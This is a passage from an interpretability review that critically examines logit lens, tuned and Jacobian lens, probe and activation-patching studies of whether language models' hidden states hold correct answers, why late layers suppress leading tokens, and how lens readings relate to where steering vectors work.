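| One key, three values | 256 | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0.354 |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.124 |

In the easiest setting, the probe recovered the correct word from the final layer on 74% of the errors. So the information was still present at the end of the network, but the model didn't use it in its output. At the final layer the lens matches the model's output exactly, so it would have ranked a wrong word first on all of these trials.

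The correct word may have ranked high in that setting. In a similar run, its logit was on average only 1.02 below that of the best wrong candidate, which makes it about 36% as likely. A top-five test might often have detected it. With 512 filler tokens, the average difference was 5.75, which makes the correct word about 300 times less likely than the best wrong candidate. The probe's 39% with 512 filler tokens is therefore better evidence that a state can encode an answer that ranks low.

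Even so, the probe may be supplying a step that the model failed to perform. The hidden state could encode both "apple" and "banana" along with their positions in the prompt. Since the question always asks for the first value, the probe would learn from the labelled examples to read whichever word came first, regardless of the question. Asking for KEY1's value in some prompts and KEY2's in others would test this.

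Karim and colleagues express the difference between present and used as a ratio:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the correct word, H is the hidden state, Y is the candidate the model chooses, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The denominator includes information about the answer no matter how hard it is to extract, so a hidden state that merely stored the whole prompt would give it the highest possible value. The probe results are more useful because they measure only what a simple probe can extract.

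These results don't favour correcting the model in its middle layers. At the middle layer, the probe was close to chance on three of the four settings and reached only 8% on the other. The model had the value at an earlier position, where the prompt states it, and moved it to the last position in the late layers. Activation patching supports this. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the layer-33 attention output from a successful run into a failed one recovered 18% of the correct word's lost margin over the wrong word. Copying the last MLP's output lowered the margin by 20%, and Karim and colleagues conclude that late MLPs corrupt the answer. But that output came from the successful run, so the last MLP reduced this margin more when the model was right than when it was wrong, and it can't explain the failure on its own.

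The simplest remedy in the study was to repeat the correct assignment every 128 tokens, without intervening on any layer. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 0% to 99.8% on the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens.

### Correct answers from failed reasoning

Patching can also test whether a hidden state is enough to produce a correct answer in a new context. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, applied it to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. They ran each problem twice, once asking the model to reason in steps (a chain of thought) and once asking for only the number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 84.6% right with reasoning and 8.7% without. They then took the hidden state at one token of the written reasoning, placed it in the same layer at the last position of the prompt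 that asked for only the number, and let the model continue for up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half the layers.

At least one patch led Llama to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 99.7%. The only problems on which no patch worked for Llama were six of the 211 where its written reasoning had gone wrong, so nearly every failed chain of thought seems to have contained the solution.

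The number of attempts makes this much less impressive, just as picking the best layer afterwards inflates a lens result. On a sample of 100 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues found about 65,000 successful patches, or 650 per problem. Since patches succeeded roughly a quarter of the time, this implies around 2,400 attempts per problem. If each attempt had only a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with probability

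1 − 0.998^2400 = 99%

The share of patches that worked is more informative. On problems where the written reasoning had failed, the mean share was 12.57% and the median was 8.10%. Both are close to the 8.7% of all problems that Llama got right without a patch, though it probably got a smaller share of the hard ones right.

To test whether any disturbance would produce the right answer, the researchers replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length. The model still answered correctly 20.7% of the time. Success fell steadily as they rotated the vectors away from the original direction, so the content of the patch clearly matters. But 20.7% is a rate per patch and can't be compared directly with 99.5%, which is the share of problems on which at least one patch worked. The comparable figure would be the share of problems on which at least one of some 2,400 random vectors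 worked. That share could be high, but it can't be calculated from 20.7% because the successes may cluster on easy problems. The control also covered only patches that had already succeeded, so it doesn't show how often a random vector would lead to the right answer on a problem where the model's reasoning had failed.

It's also unclear whether a patch supplies the solution or only prompts the model to start reasoning. Patched runs of Llama were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when they gave only a final number. Patches from verbs succeeded more often than patches from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%), and patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%). If the patches carried a computed answer, those from numbers and late tokens should do best.

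Individual cases also support this. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears, and in its failed reasoning the model calculated 145% of 200 as 29. After a patch from the word "find", the model worked the problem out again and got the correct total of 490 fruits. Another successful patch came from the first part of "jellyfish" at layer 1, where the hidden state can hold little beyond the word itself. With a generous length limit, the best single combination of token position and layer recovered the answer on up to 80% of problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama gets by reasoning normally. Many patches may simply switch the model from answering directly to reasoning, which gives it a second attempt. Patching in the same word from the reasoning for a different problem would test this explanation.

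When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, and so had little room to start again, patching late tokens worked best. This is what one would expect if those tokens held the answer, but the result emerged only after a search over at least 50 locations.

### When a probe reads the question instead

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may not need to detect any trace of the answer. It could instead learn that questions about obscure people are hard, which any capable model's hidden states would show. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would be right. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the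 answering model's own states for all three models in mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions.

The models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. This agreement could hide an advantage of using a model's own states to predict whether it will be right, because a probe that detects when Gemma will be right would usually be correct about Llama too. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states gave better predictions on every set of factual questions, but still gave no advantage in mathematics.

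The factual advantage was small. When Ashuach and colleagues also included the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside model, the advantage for the three smaller models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUC. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The advantage began at about layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which is consistent with a model retrieving facts that another model hasn't learned. They describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't alter the hidden states.

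Question difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for the results of any classifier that only separates right outputs from wrong ones, such as the one Jiang and colleagues trained. The objection is weaker for *Inside-Out*, because difficulty is the same for every candidate answer to a question and so can't be used to rank them. Difficulty also couldn't indicate which of 50 words the probe in Karim and colleagues' study should name. For these two studies, the greater worry is that the probe learned a shortcut or completed the task itself.

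### Concepts that a model uses without writing them

A better lens might narrow the gap between what is present and what is readable. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Its estimate of how a change in h_l affects the final hidden state is an average over 1,000 prompts, and it covers later token positions as well as the current one:

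J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

Jacobian-lens logits = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

If J_l is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a high score means the hidden state tends to make the model write that token at some point, not necessarily next.

When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Under the Jacobian lens, "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. So the lens can detect unspoken concepts that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues found that the plain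 logit lens also recovered much of this content, though less reliably at early layers. The tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final output, so its failure to show an intermediate answer is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

Another experiment shows that the Jacobian lens can miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the prompt asked for the line length, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The information was present in both cases, but it took a form the lens could read only when the model needed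 to report it. Some steering vectors also change a model's behaviour even though the lens doesn't decode them into relevant words.

The lens can also show a concept that plays no part in the answer. After a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared under the lens whether the prompt asked for a famous author in that language or a continuation of the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

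The Jacobian lens reads only a small part of what a hidden state encodes about a concept. For concepts such as sports or countries, that part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In a test where the model had to think of an item and name it, swapping in another item's readable part put that item among the five most likely outputs 59% of the time, while swapping the rest of the vector did so 5% of the time. For two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the readable part changed the answer on 61% of trials, and swapping the rest changed it on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues stopped the change from re-entering the readable part at later layers.

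This favours lenses, because if a model has to convert a concept into readable form before it can report it, a correct answer that never becomes readable has little chance of reaching the output, even if a probe can find it. But most of these experiments used questions that the models answered correctly, so they don't show how often the right answer stays unreadable when a model errs. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so a name that takes several tokens may not appear.

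### What each method can establish

| Method | What success establishes | What could explain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | The hidden state favours the answer's token along the directions that the lens reads | The state encodes the answer in other directions or as several tokens |
| Probe | A simple rule learned from examples can recover the answer, or something correlated with it | The encoding is too complex for the probe, or there are too few examples |
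| Patch | Changing the state changes the output in that context | Other positions carry the same information, or the new context doesn't call for it |

Of these methods, only patching directly tests whether the model uses the patched information, but it doesn't identify what the model used, as the arithmetic patches show. A lens or probe can suggest what to look for, and a patch that changes only that component can then test whether it matters. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" both identifies what the model used and tests its use, because it changes one named concept and should produce a specific new answer.

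One could train a probe on other scholars' fields of work and check whether it gives "mathematics" at each layer for the failed question about Isaac Barrow. Rana did something close to this with average hidden states. One could then copy the hidden state from the failed prompt into a neutral prompt that calls for a field of work. If this made "mathematics" more likely than copying states from failed questions about chemists or painters did, the failed run would have contained usable information about Barrow's field, regardless of where the lens ranked "mathematics".

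## What late layers do to a leading answer

Deng's experiments showed that some right answers depend on the late layers. Switching those layers off to recover a correct answer that leads at a middle layer and then loses could therefore make other answers wrong, so it matters which components lower a leading answer and what purpose this serves.

### Late MLPs oppose the leading token

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They took the token that the model ranked first in its final output and measured each layer's effect on that token's logit in two ways. For the direct effect, they decoded only what the layer adds, holding the final normalization fixed. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt,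 let the later layers respond, and recorded how far the final logit fell.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should spread to the layers that depend on it. Later layers compensated for the damage. In one example, replacing the attention output at layer 18 of 32 made the attention block at layer 20 raise the same token's logit more. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when attention had contributed less to it. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the logit that the token would otherwise have lost.

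It isn't clear why a model learns to do this. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would favor such backups, but this model's training didn't use it.

The model could answer these prompts correctly, so its late MLPs were lowering correct answers that still ranked first. Jiang and colleagues found late MLPs lowering the correct token on failed prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat, but the Chinchilla result suggests that this lowering doesn't by itself indicate failure. The model fails when the correct token falls below another token. McGrath and colleagues measured the leading token's logit against the average of the whole vocabulary, so their results don't show whether its lead over the second-ranked token shrank.

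### Hedging against confident errors

The way models are trained offers a likely reason for lowering a leading token. The training loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a leading token is right 90% of the time, and a single alternative is right the other 10%. If the model gives the leading token probability p and the alternative the rest, then

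average loss = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

This is 0.47 at p = 0.99 and 0.33 at p = 0.90. A model that tends towards 99% confidence would therefore reduce its loss by lowering the leading token's probability, even though that token is usually right.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a form of hedging in the final layer. They combined 15 templates with 15 countries to make 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the capital's probability rose at layer 10 and then dropped sharply. The drop has two parts. First, most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first position in the prompt and copy information from it that pushes the output towards frequent tokens such as "and" and "a". Then the last MLP adds a vector that points away from the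 correct answer and towards the average of all token directions, weighted by how often each token occurs.

To undo this, Lv and colleagues blocked attention to the first position and subtracted the MLP's vector. The capital's average probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They report the same late drop in other models up to the size of Llama-2-7B, and on a second task about which company developed a product.

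The increase is large, but it doesn't show that undoing the hedging would make a model more accurate. The prompts all call for a capital, and the vector that Lv and colleagues subtracted had pointed away from the right one. If the leading answer were wrong, hedging would lower its probability too, and undoing the hedging would make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Lv and colleagues note that earlier work using ranks had missed the drop because the capital stayed in first place while its probability fell. Without examples in the prompt, the model tended towards "safe" words such as "not", which also began Llama's failed reply about Isaac Barrow. In such cases the hedge may change which token ranks first. Adding examples of the task made the drop smaller.

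Some hedging hardly changes the order of the tokens at all. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how certain neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, do this. In GPT-2 Small the hidden state has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions in that space. Entropy neurons write nearly all of their output along these directions. This barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the hidden state longer, and the final normalization then divides everything by a larger number:

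new logits ≈ old logits × (old scale / new scale)

If the top two logits are 10 and 8, the leading token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second. If the scale that divides the logits doubles, they become 5 and 4, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. The leading token loses probability but still ranks first, so greedy decoding gives the same answer.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, once letting the normalization scale change and once holding it constant. For randomly chosen neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For some of the entropy neurons, most of the effect disappeared when the scale was held constant. They found such neurons in five model families, including Llama-2-7B. One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. For example,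 after the fragment "Mes", the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced its confidence.

They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons can change the ranking of tokens because they shift a common word like "the" differently from a rare name. One in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens, which the model would otherwise predict more often than they occur, and this brings the output closer to overall token frequencies.

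A late drop in the correct token's probability can thus have different causes, which need different responses or none. If entropy neurons cause the drop, there is no wrong answer to fix under greedy decoding. A push towards frequent words may displace the answer, but the answer could still appear a few tokens later.

### The same update on two prompts

Suppose a late MLP lowers the logit of "Sydney" by 3 whenever the prompt concerns Australia. These are invented logits for two prompts:

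| Prompt | Before the update | After the update | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Sydney 9, Canberra 8 | Sydney 6, Canberra 8 | Canberra (right) |
| The host city of the 2000 Olympics was | Sydney 9, Athens 8 | Sydney 6, Athens 8 | Athens (wrong) |

Someone who studied only the Olympics error would find that the correct answer ranks first until a late MLP demotes it. Deleting that MLP's update would fix the error, but the model would then name Sydney as Australia's capital.

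Weakening the update doesn't help here either. If it is multiplied by s, the model answers the capital question correctly only when 9 − 3s < 8, or s > 1/3, and the Olympics question only when s < 1/3. If "Sydney" had started at 10 on the Olympics prompt, any s between 1/3 and 2/3 would have worked for both. Partial removal can therefore help when correct answers lead by more than wrong ones do, but otherwise one needs a way to tell the prompts apart.

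*Darkness Visible* reports real counts of this kind for the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. It identifies seven "consensus" neurons, and the more of them are active, the more predictable the text tends to be. The table gives the MLP's average effect on the probability of the correct next token:

| Consensus neurons active | Positions in the text | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
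| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

By this measure, the MLP helps on difficult text and hurts on easy text. The preprint suggests skipping it when all seven neurons are active, to save computation and improve predictions. But at those positions, where the MLP looks most harmful on average, it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. Under greedy decoding, skipping it there would therefore create more errors than it corrected, lowering accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The two measures differ because an MLP can take a little probability from many leading tokens without displacing them.

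Another pair of experiments in *Darkness Visible* shows a similar trade-off between facts and ordinary text. For each of 20 factual prompts, the study used an established attribution method to find the 20 neurons in this MLP that supposedly stored the fact. Setting them to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases on 17 of the 20 prompts. These neurons push towards function words such as "the", which compete with the fact. But in ordinary text the next token often is a function word. The study also zeroed a different, partly overlapping set of 20 neurons, including those that push most consistently towards function words. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.1%. Because the sets differ, this result doesn't cleanly measure how much the change that produced the 8-point gain would harm the prediction of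 ordinary text. The experiments also used only one small model, and its last MLP may be unusual.

### When the right output requires suppression

Instructions that forbid a particular word provide the clearest case for keeping late suppression. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, both with and without an instruction not to use that word. If a prompt asks for the capital of France but forbids "Paris", the model should not output "Paris" even though it is the true answer.

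On 903 of the prompts, the model gave the word a probability of at least 80% when it wasn't told to avoid it. With that instruction, its greedy answer avoided the word on 465 of these prompts and used it on 438. Under the logit lens, the word's probability rose sharply in the last layers in both groups. When the model avoided the word, the probability peaked at around layer 25 of 28 and then fell, ending at 0.22 on average. When the model used it, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86. Part of this difference follows from how the study defines failure, since a model that writes a word must have ranked it highly. But without the instruction, the two groups ended at almost the same probability, 0.93 and 0.94.

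The last layer's attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed, but by only 0.8 when it disobeyed. The last MLP raised the logit in both cases, and raised it more when the model disobeyed (12.4) than when it obeyed (9.7).

Patching gives a better idea of where the suppression happens. The study replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from the run without the instruction. In successful runs, this raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at layer 24 or 25, by 0.24 at the second-to-last layer, and by 0.38 at the last. Patching the last layer simply substitutes the answer the model gives without the instruction. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative because it shows that the last two layers can do most of the suppression themselves. They can still attend to the instruction at its own position in the prompt, so they largely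 undo the patch.

A method that restores tokens that lost probability in the late layers, like the correction Li and colleagues tested on images with misleading text, would tend to bring the forbidden word back. Removing the instruction's effect at a late layer hurts when the model follows the instruction. When the model failed to follow it, the removal helped a little, lowering the word's probability by up to 0.15, because the instruction had sometimes made the word more likely by mentioning it.

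Suppression can also be part of finding the right answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Fully trained Pythia models nearly always score the right name above the repeated one, and some of their attention heads help by lowering the repeated name's score. Early in training, Pythia-160M scored the right name higher only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying "John" to the output, but the head that lowers its score in the trained model was still almost inactive.

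Dahiya and Blondin then put the trained version of this head into the early model. In three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, this change alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training made in the right name's lead. This is strong evidence that the suppression helps cause the right answer. Removing the suppression from a trained model because it lowers a leading token would bring back some of the early errors.

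These cases also show that no single type of component does the suppressing. Attention lowered the forbidden word in Qwen2.5 and the repeated name in Pythia, whereas late MLPs lowered the correct count relative to the wrong one in most of Datta and colleagues' letter-counting results. In GPT-J, the false induction heads raised a wrong label. A plausible guess about which component is responsible can be wrong. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) predicted that the MLPs in layers 28 to 35 would suppress the incorrect answer, but patching showed that MLPs mostly promoted the correct one.

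### How later layers weaken an earlier correction

Strengthening the correct answer in earlier layers, without changing the late ones, avoids deleting anything useful, but the later layers may counteract the change. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly counteract each other even without intervention. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so if two updates have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

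The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so it can't by itself explain why a leading answer drops in the last layers.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of layer l's update reached the next layer:

input to layer l+1 = h_(l−1) + (1 + α)F_l

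They varied α from −1, which removes the update, through 0, which leaves it unchanged, to 1, which doubles it. As α increased, the next layer's update pointed more strongly against F_l, in a roughly linear relationship. At α = −1, it sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing update and so partly replaced it, mostly in early layers. This shows that the next layer's update depends on the previous layer's, although the extreme values of α create states that don't occur in normal use.

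The correction is selective. When Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer responds to a small push in each direction, the responses along the strongest parts of the previous update clustered around two values. If the response to a push δ is λδ, the push that remains after the next layer is

(1 + λ)δ

One cluster was near λ = −1, where none of the push remains, and the other was near λ = 0.5, where the push grows by half. The researchers suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and that the next layer, with more context, removes those that don't fit. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, a token that ranks high at only one layer may be a candidate that the next layer will remove, which is another reason to give more weight to a lead that lasts for several layers.

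Two steering vectors of the same length at the same layer can therefore have very different effects. Patrawala and colleagues propose choosing directions that the next layer doesn't correct. They also suggest that correction may explain why some steering experiments need very large strengths, since it begins to weaken once the previous layer's update is more than doubled. But steering strongly enough to overcome the correction may also disturb the layers' other computations.

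Suppose an edit at a middle layer adds 4 to the correct token's logit, and later layers cancel 70% of it, the share McGrath and colleagues measured. Only 1.2 remains at the output. If the correct token would otherwise trail by 2, the edit fails. It would need to add more than 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7, to succeed. The 70% figure comes from removing support for a leading token in one model, and compensation for added support could be weaker or stronger. But the logit lens applied immediately after the edit would show the full increase of 4 regardless of later layers, so only the model's final output shows whether the edit worked.

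## Whether lens readings show where to steer

The layer where a lens or probe identifies the right answer most reliably may not be the layer where adding a steering vector best changes the output as intended. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, whereas a steering vector's effect has to pass through them. So if the right answer ranks high at layer 20 and has dropped by layer 28, that does not show that layer 20 is the best place to intervene.

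*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a 2023 post about a 32-layer Llama 2 model, is an early example of using the lens as a guide to steering. On the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the lens showed words for "city" in other languages at layer 11 and relevant English words at layer 14. "Berlin" emerged at layer 19, and its probability rose from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. Mixing in the attention output from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at layer 14 made the model write that Germany's capital is "the city of Paris". Doing the same at layer 13 produced only a remark about the most popular city in the world.

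The best layer for changing the answer was therefore layer 14, where relevant English words first became readable. Those words reflected the topic of the question. The answer, "Berlin", appeared five layers later, so someone who intervened where it emerged would have picked a different layer. The post relies on a few individual examples, and the model's original answer was correct, so the post shows that intervening at this depth can change an answer but not that it can correct a wrong one.

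### A lens score for choosing the layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests the idea systematically. It gives each layer a score:

A(l) = share of prompts whose correct token ranks first under the plain logit lens at layer l

The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, and five groups of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. In each group, the study picks one answer, such as "Spanish" in geography, and computes a difference-of-means vector, v_l, at every layer between the prompts with this answer and the rest. It then adds v_l while the model processes the other prompts and measures how much the probability of the chosen answer rises. Steering therefore succeeds here if it makes a wrong answer more likely, such as "Spanish" after "In Germany, people speak".

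The lens score was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, and the steering effect followed a similar pattern. The study's summary reports rank correlations between the two across layers, ranging from 0.63 to 0.92. In its detailed results for three groups of prompts on four models, the correlations range from 0.66 to 0.93.

However, the lens score and the steering effect both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. After controlling for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant. The study also measured how much adding a small random vector at each layer changes the output. This sensitivity contains no information about the answer, yet it predicted the steering effect almost as well as the lens score did (a pooled correlation of −0.71, against 0.78). For arithmetic,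 it was a much better predictor than the lens score (−0.99, against 0.72).

For choosing a layer, it is more useful to know how much of the available effect each rule captures. These are the increases in the target answer's probability on Gemma-2-2B:

| Prompts | Best layer, found by trying all | Layer with highest lens score | Always layer 24 | Layer with most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
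| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens rule captured nearly all of the total, but always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, captured 97% of it without a lens. The rows for word changes and analogies are also weak evidence, because the study built those vectors from only a few prompts with the target answer, four for word changes and three for analogies.

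The lens rule in the table excludes the last layer. With that layer included, the rule selected it for geography, and steering there produced 0.1% of the best effect. The study attributes odd last-layer readings in Qwen and Pythia to normalization, but suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently. Even so, the lens should reproduce the model's output at that layer, but in arithmetic it scored 57.3% while the model's accuracy was 65.7%. Normalizing twice would cause this kind of mismatch and would affect only the last layer, so it wouldn't undermine the other scores.

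A better method of reading layers can lead to a worse choice of layer for steering. The tuned lens detected answers two to five layers earlier than the plain lens, but it was a worse guide to steering. Steering at the layer it chose gave 8% of the best effect on analogies and a slightly negative effect on arithmetic. A trained probe could separate the target prompts from the rest with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

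### How much of the result follows from the vectors

The study also tests which concepts can be steered at all, using 24 pairs of categories such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. Across five models, a concept's highest lens score at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never reads and steering never moves. Among concepts with a lens score above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. Each correlation in this subset is based on 9 to 14 concepts.

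The study's explanation is that the final step is roughly linear:

logits(h_l + v_l) ≈ logits(h_l) + logits(v_l)

If the lens ranks "Spanish" first on the prompts whose answer is "Spanish", the average hidden state for those prompts probably points more towards that token than the average for the other prompts does. The difference between the averages then points towards "Spanish", and adding it to the hidden state directly raises the token's logit. The same matrix converts both the hidden state and the added vector into logits, so a good part of the correlation follows from how the study built the vectors.

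For most concepts, the lens score shows where to steer because it measures the effect the steering vector would have if no later layer responded to it. On prompts about odd and even numbers, however, the vector ranked the target word below 13,000th and raised its probability by less than 0.01, even though the lens ranked the right word first 27% of the time.

This casts doubt on whether early layers are bad places to add a vector. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the final hidden state unless later layers counteract it. A vector that points towards "Spanish" could therefore work when added at an early layer. The study builds a new vector at each layer, and those built early don't point towards the answer's token, so the early failures may be due to the vectors rather than the layers. The same applies to its demonstration on prompts about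 London, where a vector built and added at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while one built and added at layer 13 had no effect. Adding the layer-22 vector at layer 13 would show whether the vector or the layer was responsible.

Steering towards "Canberra" in this way also requires a vector for Canberra, and anyone who knows to use it already has the answer. In the study, the hidden state pointed away from the target in 30% to 90% of the prompts on which steering failed. In another 10% to 35%, it looked the same as in successes, and the correct token ranked second to fifth. A top-five measure would include these cases, but the lens score counts only tokens in first place.

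### Vectors that set a task

The strongest evidence against using the lens as a guide comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on twelve tasks, such as forming plurals, naming capitals and translating English words into Spanish. Nadaf used function vectors, which induce a task without any examples in the prompt. Each vector is again a difference of means, here between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones.

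Each task had eight phrasings. Nadaf took a vector from one phrasing and tested it on another, in 4,032 combinations of model, task and pair of phrasings. Most of the vectors that worked on their own phrasing transferred well.

For plurals, past tenses and capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8 of 32, whereas correct answers appeared in the lens readings only at layers 28 to 32. In the most extreme case, steering with a vector for capitals at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, although the correct token was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of the prompts at any layer of the unsteered model.

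The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their vectors have different effects. The vector for "Spanish" raises the same token on every prompt. A function vector for capitals has to make the model answer "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't work by raising the token for either city. It has to make later layers retrieve the capital, so it must be added before they do. In line with this, when Nadaf applied the unembedding matrix to function vectors, even those with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens.

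A steering vector affects the final hidden state both directly, through its own contribution, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. An answer vector can work mainly through its direct contribution, which the lens predicts well. A function vector works mainly by changing what later layers add, and the lens provides almost no information about that change.

Nadaf's evidence that steering works early is stronger than the evidence that the answers can't be decoded. Across 72 combinations of model and task, the lens and steering both passed a 10% threshold in 58, only steering did in ten, and only the lens did in three. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the generated text, which is usually five tokens long, but the lens checks only the first token.

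The lens results after steering are particularly hard to interpret. On the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correct token reached the top ten on at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer, even with the vector added. Nadaf suggests that the vector acts through attention or MLPs without showing up in the lens readings. That could explain low readings at middle layers, but not at the last layer, where the lens reads the model's actual output. If the model goes on to write the correct capital, either the capital comes after the first token or the readings are for the wrong token. Many tokenizers, for example, have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space before it.

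Tokenization could also explain a difference between model families. In Mistral, adding the vector raised lens accuracy by up to 91 percentage points, which Nadaf takes as a sign that Mistral uses a different mechanism from Llama and Gemma. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* had to adjust its lens measurements for Mistral because Mistral's tokenizer splits off the space before a digit. Checking which tokens the lens tracked would be a simpler first step than assuming a second mechanism.

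Nadaf's activation patching doesn't clearly support layers 2 to 8 either. Patching hidden states from runs with a well-matched vector into runs with a poorly matched one restored accuracy mostly at layers 12 to 18 of Llama. These layers don't overlap with layers 2 to 8, although Nadaf describes them as overlapping with the best layers for steering. Perhaps the vector acts in stages, entering early and producing its most useful change to the hidden state at the last position by the middle of the network.

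Correcting unknown errors is more like inducing a task than steering towards a particular answer. A single vector meant to make a model more accurate has to help it answer "Canberra" to one question and "mathematics" to another, so it can't point towards either. Nadaf's results therefore suggest testing layers well before those where correct answers become readable, although these results come from inducing tasks, not correcting wrong answers.

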